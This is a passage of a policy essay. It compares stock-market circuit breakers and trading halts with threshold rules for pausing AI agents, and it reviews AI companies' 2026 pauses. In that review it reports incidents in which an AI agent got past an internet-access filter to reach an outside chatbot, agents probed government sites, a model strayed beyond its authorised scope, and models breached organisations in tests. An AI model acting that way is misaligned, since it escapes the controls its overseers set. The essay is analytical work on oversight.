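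The pause did not protect individual shares, which trade on many exchanges. Many trading firms had set their programs to stop when prices moved too far, so that staff could assess the situation. So many stopped at about the same time that some sell orders had no reasonable buyers, and certain shares sold for a penny. After the market closed, the exchanges and the brokers' regulator agreed to cancel more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from earlier ones. Each firm's safeguard made sense on its own, but together they worsened the shortage of buyers. Companies that all stop their AI agents at once could cause a similar problem for customers who depend on them.

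From June 2010, exchanges had to stop trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). Because mistaken trades set off some of these halts, the SEC approved a replacement in 2012 that blocks trades outside a band around the share's recent average price, and pauses trading only if the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds. An equivalent rule for AI agents would first reject an unusually large payment, and stop the agent only if it keeps trying to make it.

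The market-wide halts were not triggered on the day of the crash because the market as a whole fell by less than 10%, then the smallest drop that would stop trading. They had stopped trading only once since 1988, in 1997, while the new 7% level would have done so 13 times since 1962, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *“Limit Up-Limit Down” Plan and Circuit Breakers Approved* (2012). Drops of 7% triggered halts four times in March 2020, at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic.

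The new market-wide levels took effect in February 2013, 33 months after the crash. If regulators took as long to respond to an AI share that doubled every six months, they would have to set the trigger at 0.9% to keep the share from passing 40%.

### Why the pause worked there

The E-Mini traded on one exchange, so a single operator could stop all trading in it at once. All traders saw the same price, so there was nothing to estimate or dispute. Most trades could also be reversed, because traders could sell what they regretted buying, and exchanges could cancel the worst share trades that day. Pausing was also safe, because waiting five seconds to sell a contract harms nobody.

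AI agents rarely meet the conditions that would let an indicator trigger intervention. They work inside thousands of separate organisations, and no shared figure measures how much they are doing at any moment. Some of their actions, such as sending an email, cannot be undone, and stopping an agent may itself be dangerous if it controls equipment or schedules operations in a hospital. Payments come closest to meeting the conditions, because a payment network could delay every transfer from agents for a few minutes if the number or value of those transfers suddenly jumped. The network would first need a way to identify which transfers came from agents.

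### What AI companies did in 2026

Companies that stopped work on AI models in 2026 mostly did so after incidents, rather than after a published indicator crossed a set value. OpenAI announced on 18 August, five weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026).

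On 20 September an agent in another training run got past a filter on internet access and sent a query to an outside chatbot. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026) reports that OpenAI then said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (September 2026), instead links the pause to earlier incidents. OpenAI said it would resume training when it was confident it had additional safeguards. Outsiders cannot check whether this condition has been met, as they can with a 15-minute trading halt.

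OpenAI also acted on test results. According to Reuters's *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (August 2026), the company said on 7 August that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the "critical" level for cyberattacks in OpenAI's safety policy, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stronger controls. This resembles a trigger rule, but the indicator was capability rather than actions taken, and OpenAI still released Astra on 3 September, with limits on who could use it. Later that month OpenAI shelved plans to release a successor that did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026).

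An earlier version of Anthropic's safety policy committed the company to pausing development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped this pledge, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026). The company still halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). Weeks earlier, it had disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests.

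These cases suggest that a company can stop its own AI training within days, so a trigger for that response could sit close to the limit. Hiring and training people to replace agents takes far longer. The cases also show that a voluntary threshold is weak because the company that set it can change it when it becomes expensive. A company that pauses alone may lose ground to its rivals, whereas the Chicago exchange stopped all E-Mini traders together. A public rule that applied to every developer would remove that disadvantage within one country, but not between countries.

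### Objections to thresholds

Any exact threshold is partly arbitrary. Osogami makes this criticism of the EU's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. The criticism also applies to a limit on consecutive actions. The 7% level for trading halts is partly arbitrary too, but regulators could check it against fifty years of prices. No similar records exist for AI agents, so a regulator could publish a threshold, run it for a year without consequences, and adjust it before enforcing it. Even if the threshold is imperfect, everyone knows beforehand when they have to act.

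Firms will also try to stay below whatever threshold a regulator chooses. Besides padding human counts or relabelling software, they could move agents' work between subsidiaries. Suppose a group owns ten insurers of equal size and agents make 8% of the payments at each, so all ten exceed a 5% threshold. If the group moves all its agents' work to one insurer, agents will make 80% of the payments there and none at the others, and only that insurer will have to respond. Applying the threshold to the whole group as well as to each insurer would prevent this.

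The objection that a threshold will come too late is harder to answer. Kolt and colleagues argue that in closely connected systems the costs of delay multiply, while the costs of acting early often only add up. For example, if restrictions cost $2 million a week and damage starts at $1 million and doubles every week, ten weeks of restrictions cost $20 million, while waiting ten weeks lets the damage reach $1,024 million. If the damage instead grew by $1 million a week, it would reach only $11 million, and waiting would be cheaper. The case for an early threshold is therefore strongest where a fault can spread between systems, as in payments or power grids, and weaker for agents that work in isolation.

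Thresholds could also restrict useful automation. If agents make mistakes in 1% of refunds and clerks in 3%, moving 1,000 refunds back to clerks adds about 20 mistakes. A limit on the AI share of all actions would often cause such harm, because most of those actions are routine and easy to correct. A threshold on irreversible actions that no person approved makes more sense. The agents could also keep running after the threshold is crossed, with required safeguards such as a one-day delay on payments, so that someone can cancel them, and a test of whether staff could take over.
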